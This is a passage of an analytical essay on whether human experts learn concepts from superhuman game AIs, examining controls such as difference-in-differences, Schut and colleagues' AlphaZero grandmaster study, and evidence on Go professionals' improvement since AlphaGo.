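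People's impressions of their own success are not much better evidence. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between how well players thought they had done in a game and how many discs they held. Perceived success therefore accounts for about 17% of the variation in scores (0.41 squared).

An explanation becomes better evidence when somebody tests its consequences, for instance by moving Black's rook off f8 and asking about the push again.

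### Controls

To find out what caused an improvement, even with a good set of new cases and foils, researchers need a second group that spends the same amount of time studying equally good AI examples unrelated to the concept. Both groups then get the same practice, encouragement and exposure to superhuman play, so any remaining advantage for the first group must come from something about the concept examples. Schut and colleagues used random positions as this kind of control when training their student network.

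Researchers should randomly assign people to groups and cases to training or testing. Otherwise they may unintentionally put the easier positions in the final test and mistake the better results for learning. Trattner recommends rotating matched lists, so that some people practise on the cases that others are tested on. A random split can still leave the same local patterns in both the training and test sets, as may have happened with the student network, so a study also needs some test positions of a type that nobody trained on.

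Learners should be scored against a standard that is independent of the AI. *Move agreement*, the share of positions in which the learner picks the AI's preferred move, rewards people for copying the AI's quirks and mistakes, and penalizes them for choosing a different move that is equally good. In chess, a better standard could be the result of playing the position out, or the evaluation of a different, stronger engine after a long search. In medicine, it could be the result of a later biopsy. Brinkmann and colleagues scored points and agreement with the machines separately, which was easy in their game because the points did not depend on what the machines would have done.

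Suppose 40 players study one AlphaZero concept and 40 others study unrelated AlphaZero positions. Everyone then solves 25 new positions that involve the concept and 25 that have nothing to do with either group's training. The average scores (again invented) are:

| Group | Concept cases | Unrelated cases |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the concept | 68% | 61% |
| Trained on unrelated AI examples | 56% | 57% |
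| Lead of the concept group | 12 points | 4 points |

The concept group's 12-point lead on concept cases overstates what it learned about the concept, because the group is also 4 points ahead on cases where the concept is no use. It may contain slightly stronger players, or its training may have been more motivating. Subtracting one lead from the other gives the *difference in differences*:

(68 − 56) − (61 − 57) = 12 − 4 = 8 percentage points

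These 8 points are the estimated effect of the concept examples in particular. The unrelated cases must have no connection to either group's training. If they came from the second group's material, that group would do better on them, and the calculation would add its learning to the concept group's.

An 8-point difference is more convincing with more people and cases. If luck on individual positions were the only source of error, the standard error would be about 3 points with 40 players in each group, so a difference of 8 would be fairly convincing. With two players in each group, it would be about 14 points, and a difference of 8 could easily be luck. Priming could still explain a reliable difference, so the same test should include foils, and part of it should take place after a delay.

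### The protocol for "epistemic transfer"

Trattner combined several of these controls in a protocol in 2026. It concerns people who use AI to judge whether claims are true. *Epistemic transfer* is the effect of that practice on how well they later judge new claims without the AI, compared with some other way of spending the time. After a first test, chance assigns people to one of four conditions:

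- *Answer-first AI*: the AI gives its verdict and explanation before people record their own judgment.
- *Evidence-first AI*: people see the evidence and have to make a judgment before the AI reveals the same verdict and explanation.
- *Active practice*: people check comparable claims without AI, using the same other resources.
- *No additional practice*: people spend the same amount of time on something unrelated.

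Most researchers would be tempted to leave out the active-practice condition, but without it they couldn't tell whether people improved more after using the AI than they would have by working on the claims unaided. In chess, the equivalent would be a group that analyses the same positions without an engine.

After practice, the people in the two AI conditions judge more new claims, with chance deciding when the AI is available. One or two weeks later, everyone judges another set of new claims without it. Some of these resemble the practice claims, some belong to the same subject but rest on a different kind of evidence, and some need the same checking strategy in another subject. The protocol yields two quantities:

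Epistemic Transfer Effect = delayed accuracy after AI practice − delayed accuracy after the comparison activity

Tool-Removal Cost = accuracy with the AI − accuracy without it, after the same practice

In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later score 70% after AI practice, 70% after active practice and 60% after no additional practice, while having the AI at hand adds 20 points. The transfer effect is then zero compared with active practice and +10 points compared with no additional practice. Trattner calls this "verification on loan" relative to active practice. The AI improves people's scores while they have it, but they end up no more able than if they had practised without it.

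The transfer effect measures how much people can do later, but not how they do it. A positive effect could come from a new concept, better search habits or greater caution. Trattner's work on learning to check claims partly fills this gap. It includes test claims that call for a rule nobody practised, which serve the same purpose as the unrelated cases in the chess example. It also includes claims whose evidence is only just good enough, which serve as foils.

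The only data so far come from a study with a simpler design. It assigned 552 American adults to answer-first AI, evidence-first AI or practice with sources, and 474 of them returned after a median of eight days to judge 16 new claims. During the first session, people in the AI conditions were 19 to 28 points more accurate with the AI than without it. But they always had the AI for the first four claims and not for the last four, so tiredness or practice may have affected the gap. In the delayed test, the odds of a correct answer were 0.79 times as high in the evidence-first group as in the answer-first group (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.002). Because the interval includes 1, it is unclear whether the two ways of presenting the AI's answer differ in what they teach. The study also had no group without practice, so it is unclear whether either way taught people anything.

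## Did chess grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero?

Schut and colleagues (preprint 2023, journal 2025) made the most direct attempt so far to teach experts an AI's concepts. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that seem to be missing from human games, picked chess positions that illustrate them, and gave these to four of the world's strongest grandmasters to study. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the positions before studying and in 47% of a new set afterwards. To judge how much of this rise came from learning concepts, we need to know how the researchers chose the positions and what else could have raised the scores.

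### Finding a concept inside the network

AlphaZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Each search ends with one line that AlphaZero favors and many that it rejected. The researchers assumed that some concept usually explains the preference. They ignored pairs of lines that came out about equal, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

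In its simplest form, the search for a concept vector compares the favored line with one rejected line. The full version uses several rejected lines that branch off at different points. With z⁻ₜⱼ as the network's activity at step *t* of the line that branches off at step *j*, the researchers look for

the *v* with the smallest ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · z⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · z⁻ₜⱼ for every *t* ≤ T and every *j* ≤ T̃.

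T is the length of the line. T̃ is the last branching point, usually set five steps before the end so that every rejected line is long enough to contain a plan.

A three-unit network shows why the extra lines help. Suppose the units' activity is (4, 2, 1) in the favored line and (1, 2, 3) in a rejected one, so the differences are 3, 0 and −2. Suppose also that the favored line has to lead by at least 1, since otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality. The smallest *v* that achieves this puts a weight of 1/3 on the first unit and ignores the others. Now add a second rejected line with activity (5, 2, 3). The first unit is more active in this line than in the favored one, so a weight on that unit alone can't put the favored line ahead of both. The smallest *v* that works for both lines puts a weight of −1/2 on the third unit and ignores the others. With more rejected lines, the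 method is less likely to pick up something that happened to differ in a single comparison.

To decide which layers of the network to search, the researchers fed it positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions in which each layer's activity varied. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. In layer 23, which helps select the move, they produced 6,771 and 6,544. The board positions themselves varied in about as many directions in both sets (728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games), so the extra directions seem to come from what the network computes about the positions. But the difference is only about 5% in layer 19 and 3% in layer 23, and an extra direction in the network's activity isn't necessarily an idea that anyone could learn.

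The researchers also wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training, since these are more likely to be complex. They took two versions of the program 75 Elo points apart, a gap at which the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker, and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move.

### The two filters

Most of the vectors this search produces aren't useful for teaching. Some represent ideas every strong player already knows, and some fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept a concept only if a weaker network could learn it and it seemed new.

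The first filter, teachability, removed 97.6% of the candidates. It relied on the student network, the earlier version of AlphaZero whose moves rarely matched the finished program's on a concept's prototypes.

The student might improve just because it was copying a much stronger player. To separate that from learning the concept, the researchers compared four conditions:

| Student's training | Test on unseen prototypes | Test on random positions |
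|---|---|---|
| Prototypes of the concept | Learning the concept, plus general improvement | General improvement from studying the prototypes |
| Random positions from AlphaZero's games | General improvement from copying AlphaZero | General improvement from copying AlphaZero |

After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, the student played such positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of its ordinary training.

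Training on prototypes also helped the student on random positions. The best evidence that it learned a particular concept would therefore be that its lead over the student trained on random positions was larger on prototypes than on random positions (a difference in differences). Schut and colleagues compare the learning curves but do not subtract one lead from the other.

The second filter measures novelty. The researchers extracted a set of basic activity patterns from human games and another from AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild the concept's vector by adding up patterns from each set, and compared the errors that remained:

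novelty = error using patterns from human games − error using patterns from AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept only if this number was positive however many patterns they used. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first one. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, but the difference may be slight, and humans may already have had the idea. Schut and colleagues accept that any complex chess concept will be related to familiar ones, such as sacrifices and long-term weaknesses, but argue that it can still be new in how it applies to certain arrangements of pieces. The grandmasters' scores before training are a more practical check because they show whether these grandmasters could already find the moves.

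### What the grandmasters did

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. The published article does not name them, but *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, identifies them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The results do not show which scores belong to which grandmaster.

Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts that none of the others saw, for a total of 13. In the first phase, they chose a move in four positions per concept and wrote down their thoughts. In the second phase, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search. In the third phase, they chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers had randomly assigned the positions to the first and third phases.

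In one prototype from the study, White has a queen and two rooks near Black's weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn on h5 with a rook and keep attacking. AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and starts moving its pieces to the other side of the board. This plan is slow and lets Black regroup, but AlphaZero evaluates it as the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Nobody gave the grandmasters labels or told them which positions belonged together, so they had to notice for themselves what a set of solutions had in common and recognize it in a new position. This is harder than the task Gick and Holyoak's students faced after the hint, although the grandmasters must have guessed that the new positions were related to the ones they had just studied.

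| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The article gives the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6%, apparently because one extra solution is 6% of 16, but the rise from 37.5% to 46.7% is about 9 points. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

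### Checking the statistics

The grandmasters gave 11 more correct answers after studying, an average of 0.85 per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average. If that were right, the gain would be seven standard errors above zero, and chance could be ruled out almost completely.

Their own counts do not allow such a small figure. With eight concepts up, three level, two down and a total change of +11, the least scattered possibility is that five concepts gained two puzzles each, three gained one, three did not change and two lost one. The squares of those changes add up to 25, so

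standard deviation = √((25 − 11²/13) / 12) ≈ 1.14

standard error = 1.14 / √13 ≈ 0.32

If the changes were more spread out, the standard error would be larger. The published 0.12 may be the square of the standard error, since a standard error of 0.35 would fit the counts and 0.35² is about 0.12. This is a guess, because the researchers withheld individual answers for privacy.

With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is 2.7 standard errors above zero, and a result at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is significant at the usual 5% level, but it assumes the most favorable case. If scores had fallen by two puzzles instead of one on each of the two concepts where they declined, the standard error would be above 0.4 and the result would not be significant at that level.

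Other calculations give similar results. If the grandmasters had learned nothing and had a 36% chance on every puzzle throughout (their overall success rate), we would expect their scores to rise by luck on about four or five concepts, fall on the same number and stay level on about four. Their scores actually rose on eight, fell on two and stayed level on three, which is clearly better than expected from luck, but not by a huge margin. Of the ten concepts where scores changed, eight improved, and a fair coin would give at least eight heads in ten tosses about 5% of the time.

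The pooled rise of 22 points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40 points. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the answers as independent when only four people gave them. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 extra solutions. Without that player, the pooled score rises from 33% to 49%, a difference that could easily be luck.

The grandmasters probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, but nobody can say precisely by how much. Schut and colleagues call this a "preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

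### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

The article describes one concept in detail, which gives a better idea of what the grandmasters may have learned. In one of its prototypes, White is choosing a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the center. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5. If Black attacks it by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has then made one extra move, and the only difference is that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

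In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, which opens the way for the bishop behind it to attack the queen. White ignores the threat and captures the knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. On the usual scale, White has given up a queen worth nine points for a knight and a bishop worth six together, plus the pawn.

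White is better if Black's pawn is on h6, because Black's king is vulnerable, but lost if the pawn is on h7. One reason is probably that White can now attack on the h-file, since White's pawn has just left it by capturing on g4, and a king on g8 protects a pawn on h7 but not one on h6.

These two versions of the position would make a good test of whether a player has learned the idea. A player who has only noticed that AlphaZero often sacrifices its queen would make the sacrifice in both, while one who understands the role of the h6 pawn would make it only in the first. The experiment included no contrasting positions of this kind and scored only the move chosen in each puzzle.

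A player can also find the bishop move without seeing the queen sacrifice. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* gives another reason for it. If White plays the bishop straight to e3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and advance the f-pawn with a good position. That advance is weaker once the h-pawn is on h6. A grandmaster who chose the bishop move for this reason would have scored the same point.

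The grandmaster who worked on this concept solved none of the four positions before studying and two of the four afterwards. Another prototype of the concept comes from a later stage of a different game. White's king is on b1, and AlphaZero plays a quiet queen move to d2, partly to prepare a pawn sacrifice on b4, directly in front of its own king. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" and the plan with b4 "not natural".

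It is hard to see what the two positions have in common, and the researchers admit that the exact link may not be immediately clear. They describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces. They also fitted a graph relating AlphaZero's concept to ones that people have named, and found connections with gaining space and recapturing pieces. Both occur in an enormous number of games, so these connections don't narrow the concept down much.

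The grandmaster may still have recognized a pattern that neither the researchers nor the grandmaster could put into words. But researchers can't write foils for a concept that nobody can describe.

### Where learning failed

The grandmasters showed no gain on five of the 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues mention several possible causes, including harder puzzles in the last phase, concepts that are difficult to teach, and overthinking. For example, a player who has just seen a series of surprising solutions might reject a good, natural move because it seems too obvious.

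Luck could also explain these failures. With four puzzles before and four after, one careless mistake can turn a gain into no change. For the same reason, a gain of one puzzle on a single concept is weak evidence that anyone learned it.

The failures do show that a concept can pass the teachability filter without measurably improving a human expert's performance. This is not very surprising. The student network went through its examples dozens of times while the researchers adjusted its connections to match AlphaZero's choices, but the grandmasters had limited time with four examples of each concept and had to draw their own conclusions from the moves.

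### What could have raised the scores

The last phase was an unaided test on new positions, so neither learned reliance nor memory of the solutions can explain the gain.

Local patterns are harder to rule out as an explanation after a random split. The two published prototypes of the bishop concept have little in common on the board, which counts against this explanation for that concept, but local patterns may have helped more with other concepts.

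Schut and colleagues concede that priming may explain part of the gain. The grandmasters had just seen 12 or 16 positions in which AlphaZero often chose a strange-looking move. They may have concluded that the obvious move was usually wrong in this experiment and looked harder for alternatives. The researchers had, after all, selected positions that even a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero got wrong.

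By a rough calculation, more than half of the observed rise could come from grandmasters learning only to distrust their favorite move, without learning any particular concepts. Suppose that AlphaZero's move is always among three that a grandmaster takes seriously, and that the grandmaster's favorite is right 25% of the time, as in the first phase. One of the other two moves is then right 75% of the time, so a grandmaster who picks between those two at random will be right 37.5% of the time.

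The researchers reply that top players always look for moves that aren't obvious, so priming should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. This is plausible for their ordinary games. But players who already look for strange moves can still learn that those moves are likely to be right, and the second phase gave the grandmasters good evidence of this. Grandmasters may even notice it faster than other people.

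The researchers' view of how AlphaZero differs from people makes it harder to separate learning from priming. They suggest that people have fixed expectations about which ideas apply in which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If so, part of learning from AlphaZero is holding those expectations more loosely. A grandmaster who does this for an afternoon has only been primed, while one who still does it a year later, and in the right positions, has learned something. The experiment had no delayed test, so it can't distinguish the two.

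It also had no human control group. All four grandmasters studied only prototypes, so their gain includes any improvement that would have come from studying any set of AlphaZero's moves or from getting used to the task. A control would not have required more grandmasters, because each could have studied AlphaZero's solutions for two concepts and then taken the final test on those two and on a third whose solutions they had not seen. Priming would raise the scores on all three, while learning a concept would raise them mainly on the two they had studied. The comparison would have been very noisy with so few puzzles, but it would have tested whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts.

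Another weakness is that the scores measured only how often the grandmasters chose AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is so much stronger than any person that its move is normally good. Still, checking the grandmasters' other moves with an independent engine would show whether they were playing better chess or just playing more like AlphaZero.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* raises a different doubt. Its author, who writes about chess engines, thinks that people often know the idea and even see it in the position, but don't play it because they miss a critical move further along. Weighing several ideas against each other can also be harder than finding them. In that case the grandmasters' mistakes reflect how far they can calculate more than which concepts they have. The bishop move fits this explanation well. Provoking a weakness is an old idea, and it is so strong here because of a queen sacrifice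 four moves later.

This is a good explanation for the low scores in the first phase, but it does not explain why the scores rose. Nobody becomes much better at calculation by looking through a dozen solutions. The grandmasters more likely changed which moves they thought worth calculating, or how highly they rated the positions at the end of their calculations. They had learned a concept if they made those changes selectively, in positions where a particular idea works, but had only been primed if they made them everywhere.

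The grandmasters called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and said some were "something new". These comments are good evidence that the moves surprised them, which supports the claim that AlphaZero's play contains ideas outside ordinary grandmaster practice. But the comments don't establish whether the grandmasters learned the concepts. One remark, that the positions were "very complicated—not easy to understand what to do", suggests that they found the ideas impressive without always feeling they had mastered them.

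The experiment is therefore decent evidence that elite players can quickly improve at finding AlphaZero's moves in positions they have not seen, but much weaker evidence that they improved by learning the 13 concepts. There seems to be no published replication yet. One would be possible because the researchers released all the puzzles they gave the grandmasters, though not AlphaZero itself. Even a study with weaker players could compare results on the same puzzles with and without training on the matching concepts. The researchers also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies, which would help the players find out why it rejects the natural plan.

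### Signs of AlphaZero's ideas in tournament play

Tournament games give a different kind of evidence because players have months to absorb an idea, must use it without an engine, and aren't told when it applies. If they had learned only to expect odd solutions in one experiment, the effect would not carry over to their tournament games.

Several writers report that AlphaZero changed how professionals play. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) says that top players seemed to push their h-pawns more often, but calls the observation anecdotal. *Diversifying AI* (2023), which shares some authors with the grandmaster study, says that AlphaZero has influenced professional players' style and cites "AlphaZero Ideas", a 2022 paper by Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta.

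A change in style is good evidence that players have adopted something, but they may have done so in different ways. A player who pushes the h-pawn more often could be following lines prepared with an engine, copying other grandmasters who succeeded with the plan, or applying a principle. Counting h-pawn moves can't distinguish these cases, because the count would rise in all three.

Results are even less informative than style. In the fall of 2020, engines with neural networks became much stronger and were free to use. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, found that by the end of 2021 the share of draws in classical chess had risen by about four percentage points, while the distribution of players' ratings had hardly changed. Players may still have improved, because ratings depend on results against other rated players and need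 not change if everyone improves by the same amount.

The extra draws suggest that play changed, but they could come from any of the three routes. Two players will draw more often if both have memorized sound openings from an engine or if both understand defense better. The pandemic also disrupted tournaments during the same period.

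## Do professional Go players understand more since AlphaGo, or remember more?

Professional Go players have made measurably better opening moves since 2017, very probably because they have access to AI engines. They play tournament games without an engine, so relying on one during play cannot explain the improvement. It is much harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from understanding and how much from memory.

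In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture them by surrounding them, and whoever controls more territory wins. Play usually starts in the corners, where territory is easiest to enclose. Over the centuries, players have worked out standard sequences for a corner or side, called *joseki*, and professionals have memorized many of them.

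### How much better the moves became

The largest study is by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They used the engine KataGo to grade 5.8 million professional moves, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. Each move received a score:

Decision Quality Index = 100 − (win rate after the AI's move − win rate after the human's move)

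If KataGo gives its own move a 55% chance of winning and the player's move 52%, the player scores 100 − (55 − 52) = 97. A player who picks the AI's move scores 100.

After 2016 the index rose by about 0.6 points per move. The analysis controls for differences between players, so the rise is not simply due to stronger newcomers replacing weaker veterans.

In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) found a similar improvement with a different engine, Leela Zero. They studied the first 30 moves of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019. Before professionals had a superhuman engine to train with, their moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or nearly a third.

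Both studies use an AI as the standard, but game results suggest the improvement was real. Players under 28 improved more than older players, and their chance of winning rose by about three percentage points.

### What the novelty result means

Shin and colleagues' title attributes the improvement to novelty. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in their database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game with its first new sequence at move 10 therefore scores 50. Scores had drifted down for decades, because every new game adds to the database and makes it harder to play a new sequence early, but they jumped after superhuman AI arrived.

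The researchers then estimated how quality changed for these novel moves and for all others. Their model has three coefficients: 0.598 for being played after AI, −0.608 for being novel, and 0.515 for being both. Added up, they give the following averages, relative to an ordinary move before AI:

| | Before AI | After AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.598 | 0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 | 1.113 |

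Novel moves improved nearly twice as much as other moves, but they had been much worse before AI and were still slightly worse after it, by about 0.09 points. This is a more modest result than the title suggests.

Novel moves also account for very little of the overall improvement. Each game has only one, so they make up about one in 60 of the moves studied. Even with their larger gain, they contribute only about 3% of the total:

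(1 × 1.113) / (1 × 1.113 + 59 × 0.598) ≈ 0.03

They might still have helped indirectly, for instance by leading to positions that players handle better. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

A novel move may not be the player's own idea. If a professional learns a move from an engine at home and is the first to play it in a tournament, it counts as novel. The higher quality of novel moves after 2016 is therefore what we would expect if players were memorizing the engine's discoveries.

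### A new board made of familiar parts

Shin and colleagues tested for memorization in several ways. A competitive Go player who writes the blog Tuesday Born Whale argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that all their tests miss how Go players use memory. Players memorize joseki, the standard corner sequences, rather than whole boards. Early in the game the corners hardly affect each other, so a board can be new as a whole even when every part of it is familiar.

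The blogger describes a practice game that, at move 7, reached a position not found in a database of 80,000 games. By move 36, both players had still made only moves they had memorized in their local context.

Two players who know only 20 joseki could easily produce a new board. If they play one joseki in each of the four corners, a rough calculation gives 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, even before counting the different orders in which they might visit the corners. Shin and colleagues' database holds fewer games than that, roughly 100,000.

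The argument is based on one player's experience and one practice game, and the blogger is not a professional. But the blogger describes a possibility that the researchers' tests needed to rule out.

### The tests against memorization

About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's. Shin and colleagues removed these and found that the remaining moves had also improved. They reason that a player who chose a different move cannot have memorized the AI's best move for that position.

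The blogger replies that early in a game the engine often rates more than ten moves almost equally, and that players know many of them. Someone who plays the engine's third choice from memory will score about 99 and be counted as disagreeing with the engine. Players may also have memorized the first choice of a different engine.

Removing the matching moves can also make a player's other moves seem to improve when they haven't. Suppose that in 100 opening moves a player matches the AI 40 times. Of the other 60 moves, 50 lose two points each and ten, all from outdated joseki, lose eight points each. The average loss on the 60 moves is (50 × 2 + 10 × 8) / 60 = 3 points. The player then memorizes the AI's replacements for the ten bad moves. These now match the AI, so they drop out of the analysis, and the average loss on the moves that still differ falls to two points, although the player makes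 those 50 moves just as before.

This would happen only if players now match the AI more often, and apparently they do. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement between professionals and an engine of AlphaGo Zero's type has risen steeply since 2017. The effect may not explain the whole rise in the remaining moves, but it makes this test much weaker than it first appears.

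By move 21, 99% of games have reached a position not found in earlier recorded games. The quality of moves 21 to 50 still rose, and Shin and colleagues argue that nobody could have memorized the best moves for positions that had never occurred. They do not report a gain for moves 51 to 60. This is good evidence that the improvement did not come from memorizing whole boards, but the joseki objection weakens this test the most. In the practice game, both players were still relying on memory at move 36.

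If players had only memorized the AI's sequences, their replies should be no better than before once an opponent leaves the sequence. The researchers found that these replies had improved too. But while such a deviation can leave a chess player without a prepared answer, a Go opponent may just have chosen another of the ten nearly equal moves or started a familiar joseki in a different corner, so the player may still have a memorized reply.

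Many of these replies probably also come very early. If each move had a 40% chance of matching the AI's, 84% of opponents would have deviated from the AI's sequence by their second move. The real figure is likely lower because the first few moves are the most standardized. Still, a deviation as early as move 4 hardly gives a professional an unfamiliar position.

To find out whether players were merely repeating novelties that an engine had found first, the researchers generated 600,000 moves of AI self-play and inserted them into the record just before superhuman AI arrived. Any human game that repeated one of these sequences would no longer count as new at that point. The jump in novelty hardly changed, and it remained when they looked only at novel moves that differed from the AI's choice.

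At 60 moves a game, 600,000 moves is about 10,000 games. That is far too few to contain most combinations of even 20 joseki, so players who had copied all their corner sequences from an engine would still produce positions not in the enlarged record.

Memorizing new joseki should even increase novelty. If players replaced five of their 20 joseki with new ones and used all 20 equally often, 68% of games would have a new joseki in at least one corner (1 − 0.75⁴). New sequences can also become common while players grow more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI advanced knowledge while reducing diversity, which is roughly what would happen if everyone learned the same new joseki.

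The tests show that players aren't reproducing whole AI games move by move, but none of them rules out that players have memorized joseki.

### What joseki memory leaves out

The joseki explanation isn't complete either. The blogger estimates that five to ten of the roughly 30 moves a player makes before move 60 are real decisions. Many of these concern which joseki to choose, or when to leave one corner for another. A joseki that builds a wall facing the center is worth more if the player has other stones nearby to work with, and a player can't judge that just by remembering the sequence. If professionals now make these choices better, part of their improvement comes from something more general than memorized sequences.

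An amateur's account shows what this might look like. In *AI makes humans better*, a forum discussion of Shin and colleagues' paper, Knotwilg credits frequent engine analysis with teaching general rules such as "avoid slow connections". In one game, Knotwilg could either back off, which is the usual advice, or play a *pincer*, a move that attacks a stone from the other side. Knotwilg played the pincer because the left side was already solid and low while the lower side was open, so building strength toward the lower side was worth more.

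This is close to what Hills means by understanding, since Knotwilg knows the rule and can say why it does not apply here. It is also a single example that the player chose, and Knotwilg does not claim to know whether professionals learn the same way.

Another forum member suggests a different reason for the increase in novelty. Before engines, a player who tried an unusual move and lost could not easily tell whether the idea was bad or a later mistake was to blame. An engine can evaluate the idea separately, so experimenting has become less risky. If this is right, players came up with some of the new moves themselves and used engines mainly to evaluate them.

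### Why open-source engines helped more than AlphaGo's games

The earlier study *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) offers better evidence about how players learned. It examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020 and calculated the gap in win rate between each move and Leela Zero's choice. The gap averaged 3.52 percentage points.

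The study compared three periods. The first ended in March 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In the second, players could study the moves in AlphaGo's games but had to guess at the reasons for them. The third began in October 2017 with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source engine that players could run on any position. It showed them candidate moves, a win rate for each, and the predicted continuation.

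The gap barely narrowed after AlphaGo's victory but shrank markedly after Leela Zero's release. The researchers conclude that professionals learned little from the AI's actions and much more from its "reasoning processes".

South Korean men have to serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little or no access to engines, which made them a comparison group. Their gap stayed about the same, with a significant change in only one month, while it shrank for players who had access.

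*Computers and chess masters*, a later review, takes this as evidence that AI caused the improvement. Choi and colleagues' 2021 study supports that conclusion. It found that players in China and South Korea, where interest in AlphaGo was intense, improved by 0.23 to 0.32 percentage points more than players in Japan, where interest was weaker.

The military comparison is limited because soldiers could play in at most one tournament a month, so their monthly averages are noisy and a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. They also had less time for every other kind of practice. But together with the timing and the differences between countries, the comparison is strong evidence that access to engines caused most of the rise.

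The study does not show that players came to understand more. The "reasoning processes" it refers to are win rates and lines of play, not reasons. Players can use this information in at least two ways. They can try a different answer for the opponent, follow the engine's refutation, and discover which stone makes the move work, which is a good way to acquire a concept. Or they can go through every branch of a joseki and memorize the engine's answer to each.

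Open-source engines made both understanding and memorizing much easier. AlphaGo's published games left out most branches of most joseki, but Leela Zero could work through all of them in an evening. A player who wanted only to memorize would therefore also have gained little in 2016 and a lot from late 2017.

Some evidence suggests that professionals treat engines as oracles. Choi and colleagues quote Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, as saying that engines had made the traditional discussion between players after a game "almost meaningless", because the engine shows exactly where the win rate dropped. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day by replicating the AI's moves. Still, Shin's moves match the AI's only a little over 37% of the time, so even he must choose most of his moves in some other way.

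Go players accepted judgments about moves on authority long before AI. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a reply on the eighth move of one opening that was popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional games. Some players may have understood his objection, but they could have dropped the move without understanding it.

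An experiment could compare two ways of using an engine. One group of players would see only the engine's preferred move in a large set of positions, and a second group would see the same moves with win rates and variations. If the second group did better on new local patterns as well as the ones they had studied, the win rates and variations would have taught them more than which moves to play.

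### How far into the game the gains reach

The later in a game an improvement appears, the harder it is to explain by memorized joseki (standard corner sequences). The blogger says that players have not improved after move 60, when the decisive fights usually take place, and concludes that they copy patterns without understanding them well enough to use them later in the game.

This seems to rest on a confusion about how the 2021 study counts moves. The study found improvement in each player's first 50 moves, which span about the first 100 moves on the board because the players alternate. Shin and colleagues may have caused the confusion, because their 2023 paper cites the earlier one for the statement that learning is concentrated in moves 1 to 60, without mentioning that the two papers count moves differently.

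The 2021 study found the largest gap between professionals and the AI at moves 31 to 60, which seems to conflict with the blogger's claim that the important decisions come after move 60. But by the same correction, these are roughly moves 61 to 120 on the board, which fits the claim.

Professionals improved beyond move 60, when local positions start to interact. This counts against an explanation based purely on joseki, but not decisively. The improvement was smaller than in the opening and had disappeared by about move 100. Better joseki may also leave players with easier positions at move 70, where they would make fewer mistakes even if their skill at that stage had not changed.

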